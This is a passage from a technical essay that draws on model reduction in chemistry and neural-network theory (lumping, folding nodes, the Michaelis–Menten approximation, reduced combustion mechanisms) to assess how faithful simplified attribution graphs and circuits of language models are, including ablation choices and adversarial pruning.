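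Constrained lumping also allows one variable to contribute to several merged variables. Supernodes, by contrast, usually don't overlap, which makes them easier to name but leaves fewer ways to merge features accurately.

### Approximate lumping

When no exact reduction exists, we can measure how far a proposed one is from being exact. Leguizamon-Robayo and colleagues define the *deviation* of L at a state x as

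$$\mathrm{dev}_L(f, x) = \big\lVert L f(\bar{L} L x) - L f(x) \big\rVert$$

The matrix $\bar{L}$ turns the merged values back into a full state by dividing each total among its members in fixed proportions. The deviation is the change this redistribution causes in the rates of the merged variables. It is zero for every state if and only if the lumping is exact.

In the example with p and q, merging them into p + q and dividing the total equally turns the state (2, 0) into (1, 1). The target's input changes from 6 to 4, so the deviation is 2. In general, the deviation is |p − q|, the same as the error of the merged edge.

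Leguizamon-Robayo and colleagues prove an upper bound on the error in the merged variables that is proportional to the largest deviation during the simulation. But like the bound for reduced networks with errors in their rates, it grows exponentially with time, and they say it isn't tight enough to use in practice. Instead, they choose a maximum number of variables, search for the smallest tolerance that reduces the model to that size, and then simulate the original and reduced models to measure the error.

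One test case is a 24-variable model of a receptor on the surface of a cell. The observable is the amount of receptor with a phosphate group attached at a certain site. It is the sum of ten of the variables and ends at 100.

| Variables | Error at the end | Largest error on the way |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | almost 0 | 0.0002 |
| 17 | 0.008 | 48.6 |
| 14 | 0.008 | 48.9 |
| 9 | 100 | 100 |
| 8 | 100 | 100 |

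The model with 19 variables is an exact reduction. The one with 14 reaches the right final value but is off by almost half of that value along the way, so it is suitable only when the time course doesn't matter. The models with nine and eight variables are completely wrong. A small increase in tolerance, from 0.0234 to 0.0300, was enough to reduce the model from 14 variables to nine and make its final value useless.

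Other models show that the error is hard to predict from the size of the reduced model. A 39-variable model of a fungus's daily clock had a final error of 0.016% when reduced to five variables, but 33% when reduced to four. A 17-variable model of cell death had a final error of 1% when reduced to 14 variables, 93% with 12, 85% with seven and 18% with two. The two-variable model can hardly describe the biology better than the 12-variable one. It probably happens to end closer to the right value.

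Approximate lumping is most convincing when a model is nearly symmetrical. Leguizamon-Robayo and colleagues took a 1,032-variable model of a protein with five binding sites and randomly changed its rate constants by up to 5% so that no exact reduction remained. A reduced model with four variables still predicted the final value of the observable to within 0.6%. Finding the reduction took more than six hours, while simulating the full model took 13 seconds, so it saves time only if someone runs the model very often. It is still worthwhile for a reader who wants to understand the protein, because four variables are easier to follow than 1,032.

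The features in a supernode, such as three for different spellings of "Digital", may have nearly equal weights, just as the binding sites have nearly equal rates. If so, the deviation on typical prompts would be small and the supernode would be safe. Calculating this deviation for direct edges takes little more than multiplying the activations by the weights, and it would reveal a problem that steering the whole supernode can't.

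### Merging neurons with a proved error limit

Computer scientists have their own version of lumping, called *bisimulation*, which treats two states of a system as equivalent if they behave alike at every step. *Bisimulations for Neural Network Reduction* (2021) applies the idea to neural networks by grouping neurons within each layer. Two neurons can share a group only if they use the same activation function, their biases differ by at most δ, and their total incoming weights from each group in the previous layer also differ by at most δ.

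If δ is zero, neurons in the same group always have the same activation, so one neuron can replace them all. This is the counterpart of backward equivalence and works despite thresholds. If δ is larger than zero, the replacement causes an error, which can grow from layer to layer. For ReLU neurons, an error of ε in one layer becomes at most

$$\varepsilon' = n\,w_{\max}\,\varepsilon + (m\,v_{\max} + 1)\,\delta$$

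in the next, where n is the number of neurons in the earlier layer, m is the number of groups they form, $w_{\max}$ is the largest weight and $v_{\max}$ the largest activation.

The bound loosens quickly with depth. For layers of 100 neurons in 20 groups, with weights of up to 0.5, activations of up to 1 and a δ of 0.01, the error after one layer is at most 21 × 0.01 = 0.21 if the inputs are exact. After two layers the bound is 50 × 0.21 + 0.21 ≈ 10.7, more than ten times the largest activation. For the JumpReLU features in attribution graphs, the bound would also need the same safety margins as the one for dropped nodes.

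*Approximate bisimulation* can avoid adding up worst cases layer by layer. *Approximate Bisimulation Relations for Neural Networks* (2022) compares a large network with a compressed one by joining them into a single network that takes the shared input and returns the difference between their outputs. Reachability analysis, which calculates all the outputs that a given set of inputs can produce, then bounds this difference. The same could work for a local replacement model and its supernode graph, if the supernode graph had rules for computing its values and the researcher specified a range of feature activations. The method compares only final outputs, so the researcher would also have to add each named intermediate step as an output. Otherwise, a graph whose supernodes mix unrelated features could still pass.

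## When an intermediate node can be folded into its connections

Merging suits features that play similar roles in parallel. When a feature is part of a chain and mostly passes a signal along, an analyst can instead fold it into the edges between its neighbours. Folding preserves the feature's contribution, which would be lost if the feature were dropped, and doesn't require equal weights, as merging into a plain sum does. But for folding to be accurate, the removed feature must keep responding to its inputs in the same way.

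### Adding up the paths

Without thresholds, folding is exact. In the four-node graph from the first section, a acts on d through b and c. If we fold both, the new edge from a to d has a weight of 1.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 3.5, so when a = 2, d still receives the full 7.

In a larger graph, let K be the kept nodes and F the folded ones, and let $W_{KF}$ contain the weights from F to K, and so on. The folded nodes have the values

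$$x_F = W_{FK}\,x_K + W_{FF}\,x_F \quad\Longrightarrow\quad x_F = (I - W_{FF})^{-1}\,W_{FK}\,x_K$$

Substituting this into the equations for the kept nodes gives the new weights between them:

$$W' = W_{KK} + W_{KF}\,(I - W_{FF})^{-1}\,W_{FK}$$

The first term contains the original direct edges. The inverse equals $I + W_{FF} + W_{FF}^2 + \cdots$, as in the influence calculation, so the second term sums all paths from one kept node to another that pass only through folded nodes. Here the weights keep their signs and are not normalised.

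Mathematicians call $I - W'$ the *Schur complement* of $I - W$ with respect to the folded nodes. Electrical engineers use the same operation to shrink circuits and call it *Kron reduction*. Dörfler and Bullo (2011), in *Kron Reduction of Graphs with Applications to Electrical Networks*, divide a circuit into boundary nodes, which they keep, and interior nodes, which they eliminate. The smaller circuit has exactly the same relation between currents and voltages at the boundary nodes. If current enters at an interior node, a second matrix distributes it among the boundary nodes. An attribution graph needs the same correction when a folded feature receives input from a bias or an error node, because that input must still reach later features.

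Folding reduces the number of nodes but can increase the number of edges. In one of Dörfler and Bullo's examples, three wires of conductance 1 meet at a central node, and removing that node leaves a triangle of three wires, each with conductance 1/3. The number of wires stays the same here, but a star with ten wires would become a network with 45. Similarly, a feature with ten inputs and ten outputs has 20 edges, and folding it can replace them with 100. Folding makes a graph easier to read mainly when the removed feature has only one or two inputs or outputs.

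Folding can also hide opposing contributions. Suppose node s contributes +3 to node t through one feature and −3 through another. Folding both features gives an edge of zero, so s and t look unconnected, although ablating either feature would change t by 3. Analysts can avoid this by recording the positive and negative path totals separately.

### When a gate closes

In the local replacement model, only the features' thresholds can make folding inexact. Folding loses no information about the kept nodes as long as every folded feature that was active stays active and the inactive features omitted from the graph stay inactive. While a folded feature stays active, its output remains the same linear function of its inputs. The kept nodes can switch on and off freely because their own thresholds are still in the graph.

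A small example shows what happens otherwise. A source s acts on a target t both directly and through a feature m:

$$m = \mathrm{ReLU}(0.5s - 0.2), \qquad t = 0.3s + 2m$$

While m is active, we can replace it with 0.5s − 0.2, which gives

$$t = 0.3s + 2(0.5s - 0.2) = 1.3s - 0.4$$

This is exact for s of at least 0.4. Below that, m is zero and t is simply 0.3s.

| s | m | True t | Folded t |
|---|---|---|---|
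| 1 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.06 | −0.14 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.4 |
| −1 | 0 | −0.3 | −1.7 |

At s = 0.2, even the sign of t is wrong in the folded graph. A feature with a threshold of zero and t as its input would be active in the full graph but inactive in the folded one.

The last two rows matter most in practice because researchers usually test a graph recorded at s = 1 by setting s to zero or multiplying it by −1. Both interventions close the gate, so the folded graph fails these tests. A smaller change, such as reducing s by a third, would keep s within the range where folding is exact.

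The opposite mistake can occur if the researcher records the graph at s = 0.2. Because m is inactive there, it doesn't appear in the graph, which leaves t = 0.3s. At s = 1 this graph predicts 0.3 instead of 0.9. Anyone who applies an attribution graph to other inputs therefore assumes that closed gates stay closed, even if nobody has folded a node.

With a JumpReLU, the error appears suddenly. If m had a threshold of 0.1, it would switch off when s fell below 0.6, and the folded value of t would immediately be 0.2 too high.

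We can calculate the valid range of a folded graph exactly. The input $h_j$ to each folded feature is a weighted sum of the kept nodes plus a constant. The feature is active when $h_j > \theta_j$, where $\theta_j$ is its threshold, so this condition is one linear inequality in the kept nodes. Omitted inactive features add inequalities in the other direction. Folding is exact wherever all the inequalities hold, at least in the local replacement model. Chemists need interval arithmetic to guarantee a valid range for a reduced reaction network, but here the conditions follow directly from the weights. A researcher could list the few features closest to their thresholds beside the folded graph.

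### How chemists eliminate an intermediate

Chemists fold short-lived substances with the *quasi-steady-state approximation*, which Gorban and colleagues trace back to Max Bodenstein in 1913. The standard example is the enzyme reaction of Michaelis and Menten. An enzyme E binds a substrate S to form a complex C, which either falls apart again or releases a product P:

$$\mathrm{E} + \mathrm{S} \;\underset{k_b}{\overset{k_f}{\rightleftharpoons}}\; \mathrm{C} \;\overset{k_{cat}}{\longrightarrow}\; \mathrm{E} + \mathrm{P}$$

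With E₀ for the total amount of enzyme, the complex changes at the rate

$$\frac{dC}{dt} = k_f\,S\,(E_0 - C) - (k_b + k_{cat})\,C$$

The approximation assumes that the complex quickly reaches a level at which it forms as fast as it disappears. Setting the rate to zero and solving for C gives

$$C = \frac{E_0\,S}{K_M + S}, \qquad K_M = \frac{k_b + k_{cat}}{k_f}$$

The product then forms at the rate $k_{cat}\,C$, which depends only on the substrate. This is the Michaelis–Menten rate law. As in the gated example, we solved the intermediate's equation and substituted the answer. But m satisfies its equation exactly, whereas the rate of change of C is only approximately zero.

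Lee Segel and Marshall Slemrod worked out when this is justified. Near the start, the complex approaches its steady level in a time of about $1/(k_f(S_0 + K_M))$, where S₀ is the initial amount of substrate. Binding alone would use up the substrate in a time of about $1/(k_f E_0)$. The substrate hardly changes while the complex forms if the first time is much shorter than the second, which means that

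$$\varepsilon = \frac{E_0}{S_0 + K_M} \ll 1$$

### One safe case and one unsafe case

*Misuse of the Michaelis–Menten rate law for protein interaction networks* (Kim and Tyson, 2020) simulates the reaction with $K_M = 1$, $S_0 = 9$ and two amounts of enzyme. With $E_0 = 1$, $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, and the rate law follows the full simulation closely. With $E_0 = 10$, $\varepsilon$ is 1, and the predicted amount of product is far from the true amount.

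The reason is that the rate law is based on the assumption that all 9 units of substrate are free. With E₀ = 10, it gives 10 × 9/(1 + 9) = 9 units of complex, which would bind all the substrate and leave none free, contrary to the assumption.

Kim and Tyson recommend a modified approximation that avoids this contradiction. It replaces the free substrate with the total of free and bound substrate, $\hat S = S + C$, which decreases only when product forms. Setting the complex's rate of change to zero then leads to a quadratic equation with the solution

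$$C = \tfrac12\left[E_0 + \hat S + K_M - \sqrt{(E_0 + \hat S + K_M)^2 - 4E_0 \hat S}\,\right]$$

In their simulations this version matches the full model in both cases, so we can use it to measure the errors. Since $k_{cat}$ is 1 here, the amount of complex equals the rate at which product forms.

| | E₀ = 1 (ε = 0.1) | E₀ = 10 (ε = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| No product yet, Michaelis–Menten | 0.90 | 9.0 |
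| No product yet, modified version | 0.89 | 6.8 |
| 5 units of product, Michaelis–Menten | 0.80 | 8.0 |
| 5 units of product, modified version | 0.76 | 3.5 |

The two rates differ by at most a few percent in the safe case, but in the unsafe case the Michaelis–Menten rate is about a third too high at first and later more than double the correct rate.

The modified version has limits too. Kim and Tyson consider it generally good for any ratio of enzyme to substrate, but *On the anti-quasi-steady-state conditions of enzyme kinetics* (2021) rejects the claim that any quasi-steady-state approximation is "roughly valid" over the whole parameter range.

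### What a small ε guarantees

We can't tell how large the error is from a small ε alone. Eilertsen, Schnell and Walcher (2023), in *Rigorous estimates for the quasi-steady state approximation of the Michaelis-Menten reaction mechanism*, explain that time-scale arguments can't provide the size of the error. They prove error bounds by other means, for small amounts of enzyme with everything else held fixed.

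If the rate law starts from S₀ at time zero, the error in the substrate, as a fraction of S₀, is of order ε. But in many experiments, measurements begin after the complex has formed, and the experimenter assumes no substrate has been lost by then. That assumption causes most of the error, which is then of order ε log(1/ε). At ε = 0.01, these expressions are 0.01 and 0.046.

"Of order ε" still leaves room for a large constant. In the safe case above, the better of their two explicit bounds comes to about 99 times the initial substrate, which is useless because the error can't exceed the initial amount. Bringing that bound down to 10% would take roughly a thousandth of the enzyme. Their simulations suggest a much smaller limit,

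$$\varepsilon\,\frac{K_S + S_0}{K_M + S_0}, \qquad K_S = \frac{k_b}{k_f}$$

which is about 0.1 in this case, but they couldn't prove it. As with the bounds for dropped nodes, the proof is far more pessimistic than the measured error.

It also matters how ε becomes small. Adding substrate makes ε approach zero, but Eilertsen, Schnell and Walcher warn that the approximation is incorrect in that limit. Chemists have also proposed other ratios, which can lead to a different conclusion than ε does. For instance, E₀/K_M is 1 in the safe case. It is one of the ratios that determine accuracy late in the reaction, when little substrate is left.

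### Switches that don't exist

Outside its valid range, the Michaelis–Menten approximation can predict behaviour that the full system doesn't have. Kim and Tyson simulate a protein that one enzyme activates by adding a phosphate group and another deactivates by removing it. When both enzymes are scarce, a slight increase in the activating enzyme switches nearly all of the protein on. When the deactivating enzyme is as abundant as the protein, the full model responds gradually, but the approximation still predicts a sharp switch.

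The error is more serious inside a larger network. Kim and Tyson let the active protein stimulate production of the enzyme that activates it. The Michaelis–Menten version then has two stable states whenever the enzyme's basic production rate is between 0.19 and 0.82, while the full model always has just one.

Some early cell cycle models by Tyson and colleagues had this flaw. They predicted two stable states at certain transitions, and experiments confirmed that cells have them. But the models could no longer produce two stable states once researchers wrote out all the reactions, so they didn't explain why cells have them.

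The approximation can also remove behaviour that the full model has. In a model of a biological clock, a repressor protein blocks its own production by binding to an activator. If the two proteins are about equally abundant and bind tightly, their levels oscillate. The Michaelis–Menten version doesn't oscillate for any choice of parameters.

The approximation is usually safe in metabolism, because enzymes are typically about a thousand times scarcer than their substrates. Signalling proteins often act on proteins about as abundant as themselves, so modellers who borrow the rate law from metabolism may not notice that its condition no longer holds. An analyst who folds a feature on one prompt and reuses the graph on another takes a similar risk.

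### What cross-layer transcoders fold

An analyst can always restore a folded node, but a cross-layer transcoder shortens paths during training, before there is a graph to inspect. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues report an average path length of 2.3 with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. The per-layer graph contains a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer transcoder collapses.

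Folding a chain of nodes into its connections improves the graph if the chain only strengthens one concept. The reader has less to follow, and the graph is less likely to have gaps. In a per-layer graph, one missing feature can break the chain and make it impossible to trace the answer back to the prompt.

But the same per-layer graph contains a loop as well as a simple chain. Some Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and Copenhagen and Denmark features then reinforce each other from layer to layer. The cross-layer graph doesn't show this loop. Ameisen and colleagues say the cross-layer transcoder is mechanistically unfaithful to the extent that the underlying model also has the loop.

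Some invented numbers show why the loop matters. Let the Copenhagen signal c start at 1 and the Denmark signal d at 0, and let each layer add half of each signal to the other:

| Layer | c | d | c with Denmark held at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.25 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1.75 | 1.625 | 1 |

Folding layers 2 and 3 gives the first Copenhagen node correct edges of 1.75 to the last Copenhagen node and 1.625 to the last Denmark node. The folded graph predicts both final signals for any starting value of c. But it has no Denmark node that could affect Copenhagen, so it can't predict that suppressing Denmark throughout would reduce the final Copenhagen signal from 1.75 to 1. Readers who only want to know how strong the signal is can fold the repeated Copenhagen features. A graph meant to explain how the model connects the city with the country needs at least one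 Denmark feature in the middle.

So far we have assumed that the transcoder folds intermediate nodes correctly, but its training doesn't ensure this, because it learns its weights from data instead of adding up the model's paths. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates the problem in a Boolean toy model with a known circuit, where the transcoder rewrites a multi-step computation as a sum of one-step computations.

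Suppose a model takes four bits, checks in one layer whether a differs from b and whether c differs from d, and checks in the next layer whether both are true. Only four of the 16 inputs pass. A cross-layer transcoder can have one early feature for each of these four inputs that writes the final answer directly into the later layer. Its outputs then match the model's on every input, but it uses a lookup table where the model uses two steps. Blocking the model's intermediate results would break the model's answer but leave the transcoder's unchanged.

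The usual sparsity penalty favors such shortcuts. In the version that Ameisen and colleagues use, the penalty on an active feature depends on the length of its concatenated decoder vectors. A feature that writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers has a concatenated vector of length √4 = 2, while four separate features with one such vector each would have a total length of 4. The penalty also levels off for large values, so a feature that is already strong can write to additional layers with almost no increase in penalty.

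It is less clear how often this happens in language models. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* measures what share of each feature's decoder goes to later layers in open cross-layer transcoders for Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-2-2B. The share is generally above 0.8, except for a group of late-layer features that resemble single neurons, where it is around 0.5. Most features could therefore skip steps, but a feature whose concept persists through the model would also have a high share.

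*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* also reports preliminary evidence that per-layer and cross-layer transcoders sometimes lead to sharply different explanations of the same behaviour. Either explanation could be wrong, since a per-layer transcoder might also add steps that the model doesn't compute, so the steps on which they differ are worth testing. If only the per-layer graph contains a Denmark feature, researchers can suppress that feature's direction in the underlying model and see whether the later Copenhagen signal weakens.

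### Folding in a network without time

The chemical approximation requires that the complex adjusts faster than the substrate changes. A feature doesn't need this condition, because the model calculates its value from its inputs in a single pass and the feature therefore satisfies its equation exactly. An attribution graph has no counterpart to the initial period in which the complex builds up.

An enzyme that binds a molecule removes it from the free supply, which is why the approximation failed when ε was 1. A feature doesn't use up the signal it reads, which stays in the residual stream for every other feature to read. A very strong intermediate feature is therefore no harder to fold into its connections than a weak one.

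The distance to the threshold replaces ε but works differently. Eilertsen and colleagues note that methods based on time scales become valid only as the difference in speed grows extreme, while the algebraic conditions for lumping hold everywhere. Folding an attribution graph falls between the two. It is exact within a definite range of feature values, even near its edge, but may fail badly just outside it. A greater distance to the threshold extends this range but doesn't make the graph more accurate within it.

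Large differences in connection strength can still make a folded edge easier to explain. Gorban and colleagues prove that when the rate constants of a linear reaction network differ greatly in magnitude, a much simpler network without branches or loops approximates its behaviour. The simpler network's rate constants are products of powers of the original constants, many of which drop out. In an attribution graph, if one path between two nodes is much stronger than all the others combined, the folded edge is close to the product of the weights along that path. A reader can then explain the edge by that path alone.

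The closest counterpart to a slow substrate is whatever the analyst holds constant. Chemists treat the substrate as fixed while the complex forms, and ε indicates how reasonable that is. In attribution graphs, analysts treat attention patterns and normalisation denominators as fixed while the features change. But attention doesn't respond more slowly than features do, so no ratio like ε indicates when freezing it is safe. Researchers can only find out by changing features in the underlying model and letting attention change with them.

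## How to test a simplified graph

To test a reduced reaction network, chemists first compare its ignition delays with those of the detailed network over a grid of temperatures, pressures and fuel–air mixtures. Then they simulate something they didn't use in the reduction, such as a steady flame. Circuit researchers usually do only the first kind of test.

### Tests on phenomena the reduction didn't use

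Niemeyer and Sung reduced a detailed network of 1,389 species for a petrol substitute made of n-heptane, iso-octane and toluene. They used only simulations of ignition, from 700 to 1600 K and from 1 to 20 atmospheres. The reduced network had 386 species with an error limit of 10% and 276 with a limit of 30%, and both versions met their limits.

They then simulated a perfectly stirred reactor, in which fresh fuel and air flow in continuously, mix at once with the burning gas, and leave after a set average time. If that time is too short, the flame goes out. The 386-species network closely reproduced the temperature and the extinction point in every case, but the 276-species network had noticeable errors in half of them. At 20 atmospheres, with exactly enough oxygen to burn the fuel, it severely underestimated the temperature of the burning gas.

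To find the cause, they reduced the network for each fuel separately. The toluene network still worked in the reactor after the first stage of the reduction, which drops species with low scores. The damage came from the second stage, which removes borderline species as long as the ignition delay stays within its limit. Exempting more species from this stage gave a network for the mixture with 301 species:

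| Species | Ignition delay | Stirred reactor | Flame speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 386 | within 10% | close in all cases | within 3.8% |
| 301 | within 30% | close in all cases | within 5.5% |
| 276 | within 30% | large errors in some cases | poor |

The last two networks predicted nearly identical ignition delays, so a finer grid of ignition tests would hardly have distinguished them. But only the network with the 25 additional species succeeded in the reactor.

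Another test varied the proportions of the three fuels. The error of the 386-species network stayed around 10% for most blends but was higher near pure iso-octane and pure n-heptane. The error of the 276-species network rose well above 30% as the proportions moved away from those of the original blend. When Niemeyer and Sung included the pure fuels in the reduction, using the same settings that had produced the 276-species network, the reduced network needed 576 species.

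A network can also fail suddenly as it shrinks. In *Development of Efficient and Accurate Skeletal Mechanisms for Hydrocarbon Fuels*, Zhong, Ma and colleagues (2015) reduced a 71-species network for ethylene. Versions with 25 and 24 species accurately predicted both ignition delay and flame speed, but a version with 19 no longer represented the correct reaction processes.

Ignition can't stand in for everything else because pollutants such as nitrogen oxides form on time scales orders of magnitude longer (Stagni, Frassoldati and colleagues, *Skeletal mechanism reduction through species-targeted sensitivity analysis*).

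The usual tests of a circuit resemble the ignition test. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), for example, sets two conditions for a good circuit. Replacing everything outside the circuit with its average activity should leave the output measure almost unchanged, and replacing the circuit should degrade that measure as much as replacing the whole model does. The second condition is a useful addition, but both use the same output measure on the same dataset.

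Some researchers also compare their circuits with random ones. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that each of 75 circuits did better than all 100 random sets of edges of the same size. This test is very easy to pass. If a chemist picked 276 of the 1,389 petrol species at random, the chance of including oxygen and all three fuels would be about 0.15%, so even the network that failed in the reactor would do better than almost every random one.

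A simplified circuit graph can be tested on a quantity that the pruning didn't try to preserve, such as the activation of an intermediate feature or the effect of changing that feature.

### Perturbing the replacement model

On 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the attribution graph and recorded how the activations of later features changed. The size of the change, relative to the later feature's original activation, had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the ablated feature's influence on the later one in the graph. Few pairs had a large influence but no effect under ablation, or the reverse.

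Influence is therefore a good guide to which features are worth investigating. But a rank correlation compares only the order of the effects, not their sizes. Influence also has no sign, so the test couldn't detect a graph that showed every increase as a decrease.

Mazur and colleagues designed a similar test for their graphs of an image generator. In each of 86 graphs, they took 30 features, ablated each one in the original model, and compared the effect on the other 29 with the graph's prediction. They had chosen the graphs as case studies, but testing all 870 ordered pairs in each graph kept them from picking only the convincing arrows. Their conservation check, by contrast, shows only that a graph agrees with the local replacement model.

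Ameisen and colleagues also tested the local replacement model against the underlying model. They changed the activity at one token position in both, kept attention frozen, and compared the resulting changes in later layers. One layer later, the changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The similarity was closer to 0.6 for some layers and kinds of perturbation.

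The two main figures fit together. If the true change u and the predicted change v are equally long, then

$$\frac{\lVert u - v \rVert^2}{\lVert u \rVert^2} = 2\,(1 - \cos\theta) = 2\,(1 - 0.8) = 0.4$$

where θ is the angle between them. The prediction is then the right size, but its direction is off by 37 degrees, and the error is 63% as long as the true change.

The errors compound over later layers. The direction gets worse gradually, but the size can become completely wrong. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalisation denominators are the cause. If a perturbation makes the residual stream 20% longer, the underlying model scales down everything it reads from the stream by a sixth, but the local replacement model doesn't. Larger transcoders didn't solve the problem and were slightly worse in some respects. The figures also leave out any error from freezing attention, because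 attention was frozen in both models.

Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that these results seem at odds with their many successful steering experiments. One difference is that steering experiments usually test only whether an effect goes in the expected direction, and researchers can adjust the strength of the steering. In the graph for the acronym "DAG", reversing the feature that promotes "A" as the second letter had little effect on the output, but pushing it to minus five times its original value did. There are good reasons why a single feature might need a strong push, but a test is more convincing if the researcher fixes the strength beforehand and predicts how large the effect will be, preferably several layers later.

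### How the kind of ablation changes the score

The score on an output test depends on how the researcher ablates the rest of the model. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (Miller et al., 2024) re-examined the circuit for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. The circuit's discoverers had reported that it preserved 87% of the model's preference for the right name. They had ablated the attention heads outside the circuit, which left every connection between the remaining heads in place, including connections outside the circuit. When Miller and colleagues ablated those outside connections too, the score rose to almost 150%.

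Resampling ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation. Scores also rose with the number of prompts used to calculate the mean. For a circuit that distinguishes athletes by sport, switching from mean to resampling ablation reduced the accuracy to zero.

Averaging can also hide differences between the circuit and the model on individual prompts. Suppose the model scores the right answer above the wrong one by 1 on one prompt and by 9 on another, while the circuit's margins are 3 and 7. The average margin is 5 for both, so dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives a faithfulness of 100%. But dividing the margins for each prompt gives 300% and 78%, with a mean of 189%. Miller and colleagues found that faithfulness varied enormously between prompts, exceeding 10,000% on some.

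The choice of ablation partly defines the task a circuit has to perform. In indirect object identification, the model must work out that a name comes next and then choose the right one. Zero ablation removes the information that a name comes next, so the circuit has to include the parts that produce it. Mean ablation over similar sentences keeps that information, so the circuit only has to choose between names. Either ablation can be valid, but readers need to know which task the circuit is meant to explain.

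A mismatch in ablation methods can also make a good search algorithm look bad. Earlier researchers tested three algorithms on two tiny transformers compiled from known programs. They defined the correct circuits with zero ablation but searched for them with resampling, and the algorithms did fairly poorly. When Miller and colleagues used the same kind of ablation for both, and ablated edges throughout, all three algorithms found the correct circuits.

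The problem also appears in a more recent paper, *CircuitKIT*, which describes a circuit for refusing requests. The circuit recovered 85% of the model's tendency to refuse when the test replaced activity outside the circuit with values from a contrasting prompt. When a harsher ablation cut the circuit off from the surrounding computation, the model tended to comply. A score limited to values between 0 and 1 would have recorded this reversal as 0.

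*CircuitKIT* also compares ten ways of ranking components, first by patching activations and then by permanently removing the lowest-ranked components. Rankings that gave more faithful circuits under patching tended to preserve less accuracy after removal (rank correlation −0.78). One method with strong faithfulness scores kept only 57% of the original accuracy. Anyone who wants to use a circuit to shrink a model should therefore remove the low-ranked components and measure the accuracy that remains.

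The faithfulness threshold a researcher chooses can also change which model appears to have the smaller circuit. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) compares an ordinary model with an adversarially trained one. The ordinary model scored better on the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size, but its curve flattened at a faithfulness of 85% to 90%, and reaching near-complete faithfulness took a much larger circuit. At these high levels, the adversarially trained model had the smaller circuit.

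Ablating features one at a time is not a reliable test, because other features can often compensate. Chen and colleagues found that most transcoder features had no effect when ablated alone. On average, only about 185 features in Gemma-2-2B and 255 in Llama-3.2-1B had any effect. Researchers therefore have to ablate features in groups, which creates another way for a bad circuit to pass the test.

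### False success by cancellation

Suppose a model's output is the sum of four contributions, +6, +5, −4 and −2, for a total of 5. A circuit containing only the +5 contribution reproduces the output exactly, because the other three add up to zero. It would get a perfect faithfulness score, even though it leaves out 12 of the 17 units of absolute contribution.

The earlier discussion of error bounds used the cancellation ratio to show that small omissions can cause large errors when contributions nearly cancel. Large omissions can also cause no visible error if their effects cancel each other, and a search for small circuits with the right output will favour these cases. Even 20 nodes have about a million subsets, so there is often one with a combined effect close to zero. Pruning by influence is less prone to this problem because it doesn't choose nodes by checking the output after ablation.

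We can expose the false success by ablating only some of the omitted nodes. If we remove +6 but leave −4 and −2, the output falls to −1. Testing random combinations can easily miss this, because if each omitted contribution is multiplied by a random number between 0 and 1, the average output is still exactly 5.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) therefore searches for the most damaging combination. Its nodes are pieces of the model's weight matrices, called *subcomponents*, rather than features. Each subcomponent reads one direction of the model's activity and writes another. Together with a small remainder, the subcomponents add up to the original weights.

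For a finished graph, the test works like this:

1. Keep every node in the graph at full strength.
2. Give each node outside the graph a strength between 0 (removed) and 1 (intact).
3. Run the model and calculate how a small change in each strength would affect the probability of the right answer.
4. Move all the strengths a step in the direction that lowers this probability, keep them between 0 and 1, and repeat.

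Ordinary ablation tests only the case where every node outside the graph has a strength of 0. Setting them all to 1 restores the full model. If the graph contains everything important, the answer should be nearly the same at any setting in between, including settings that remove some outside nodes and keep others.

### What adversarial pruning found

Bushnaq and colleagues applied this to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. In the sentence "The princess lost her crown", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". They pruned the graph for this prediction once with only ordinary ablation and once with random and adversarial ablation as well.

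| Probability of "her" | Ordinary pruning (6 nodes) | Adversarial pruning (150 nodes) |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.586 | 0.586 |
| All other nodes removed | 0.895 | 1.000 |
| Other nodes at random strengths | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| Other nodes at adversarial strengths | below 0.0005 | 0.443 |

The six-node graph is easy to read. One path carries the information that a princess is female, and the other detects the verb "lost" and promotes a pronoun. But a particular combination of supposedly unimportant nodes almost eliminates the prediction. A test on a similar sentence wouldn't have revealed this problem, because the graph also works on "The lady lost her crown".

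Using random ablation strengths during pruning didn't prevent this failure either. The resulting graph had 14 nodes and failed the adversarial test just as badly.

The small graph correctly identifies important contributions, since its nodes correspond almost exactly to the strongest nodes on the two main paths of the larger graph. But it wrongly implies that the rest of the larger graph doesn't matter. According to Bushnaq and colleagues, the six nodes are enough to promote "her" but don't suppress the computations that would predict other words.

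They report that graphs pruned without the adversary often do much better on the task than the model itself, reaching nearly 100% accuracy, and take this as further evidence that the graphs are unfaithful. But the 150-node graph also gives "her" a probability of 1.000 when everything else is removed. This is partly because the pruning objective rewards a high probability for the right word rather than the model's own probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues mention an alternative objective that matches the model's full distribution of next words, which would be better for explaining the model's uncertainty.

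A second example provides stronger evidence for the adversarial test. On the text "< u , v", the model gives the closing bracket a probability of 0.547. Ablating certain attention subcomponents in the second of the four layers lowers this to 0.015. If the same subcomponents are missing from the 158-node graph, adversarial ablation correctly predicts this drop, giving 0.021, while ordinary ablation still gives a probability of nearly 1.

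The method takes a lot of compute. Pruning took 2,000 optimisation steps for the princess graph and 4,000 for the bracket graph, with four steps of adversarial search in each step. The search therefore added at least 8,000 and 16,000 runs of the model, forwards and backwards, for one prediction. The decomposition required about 13 billion tokens of text, a quarter of what the model was trained on, and an auxiliary network several times the size of the model. Researchers who already have a transcoder could skip the decomposition, because the adversarial test works with any nodes that they can partly ablate.

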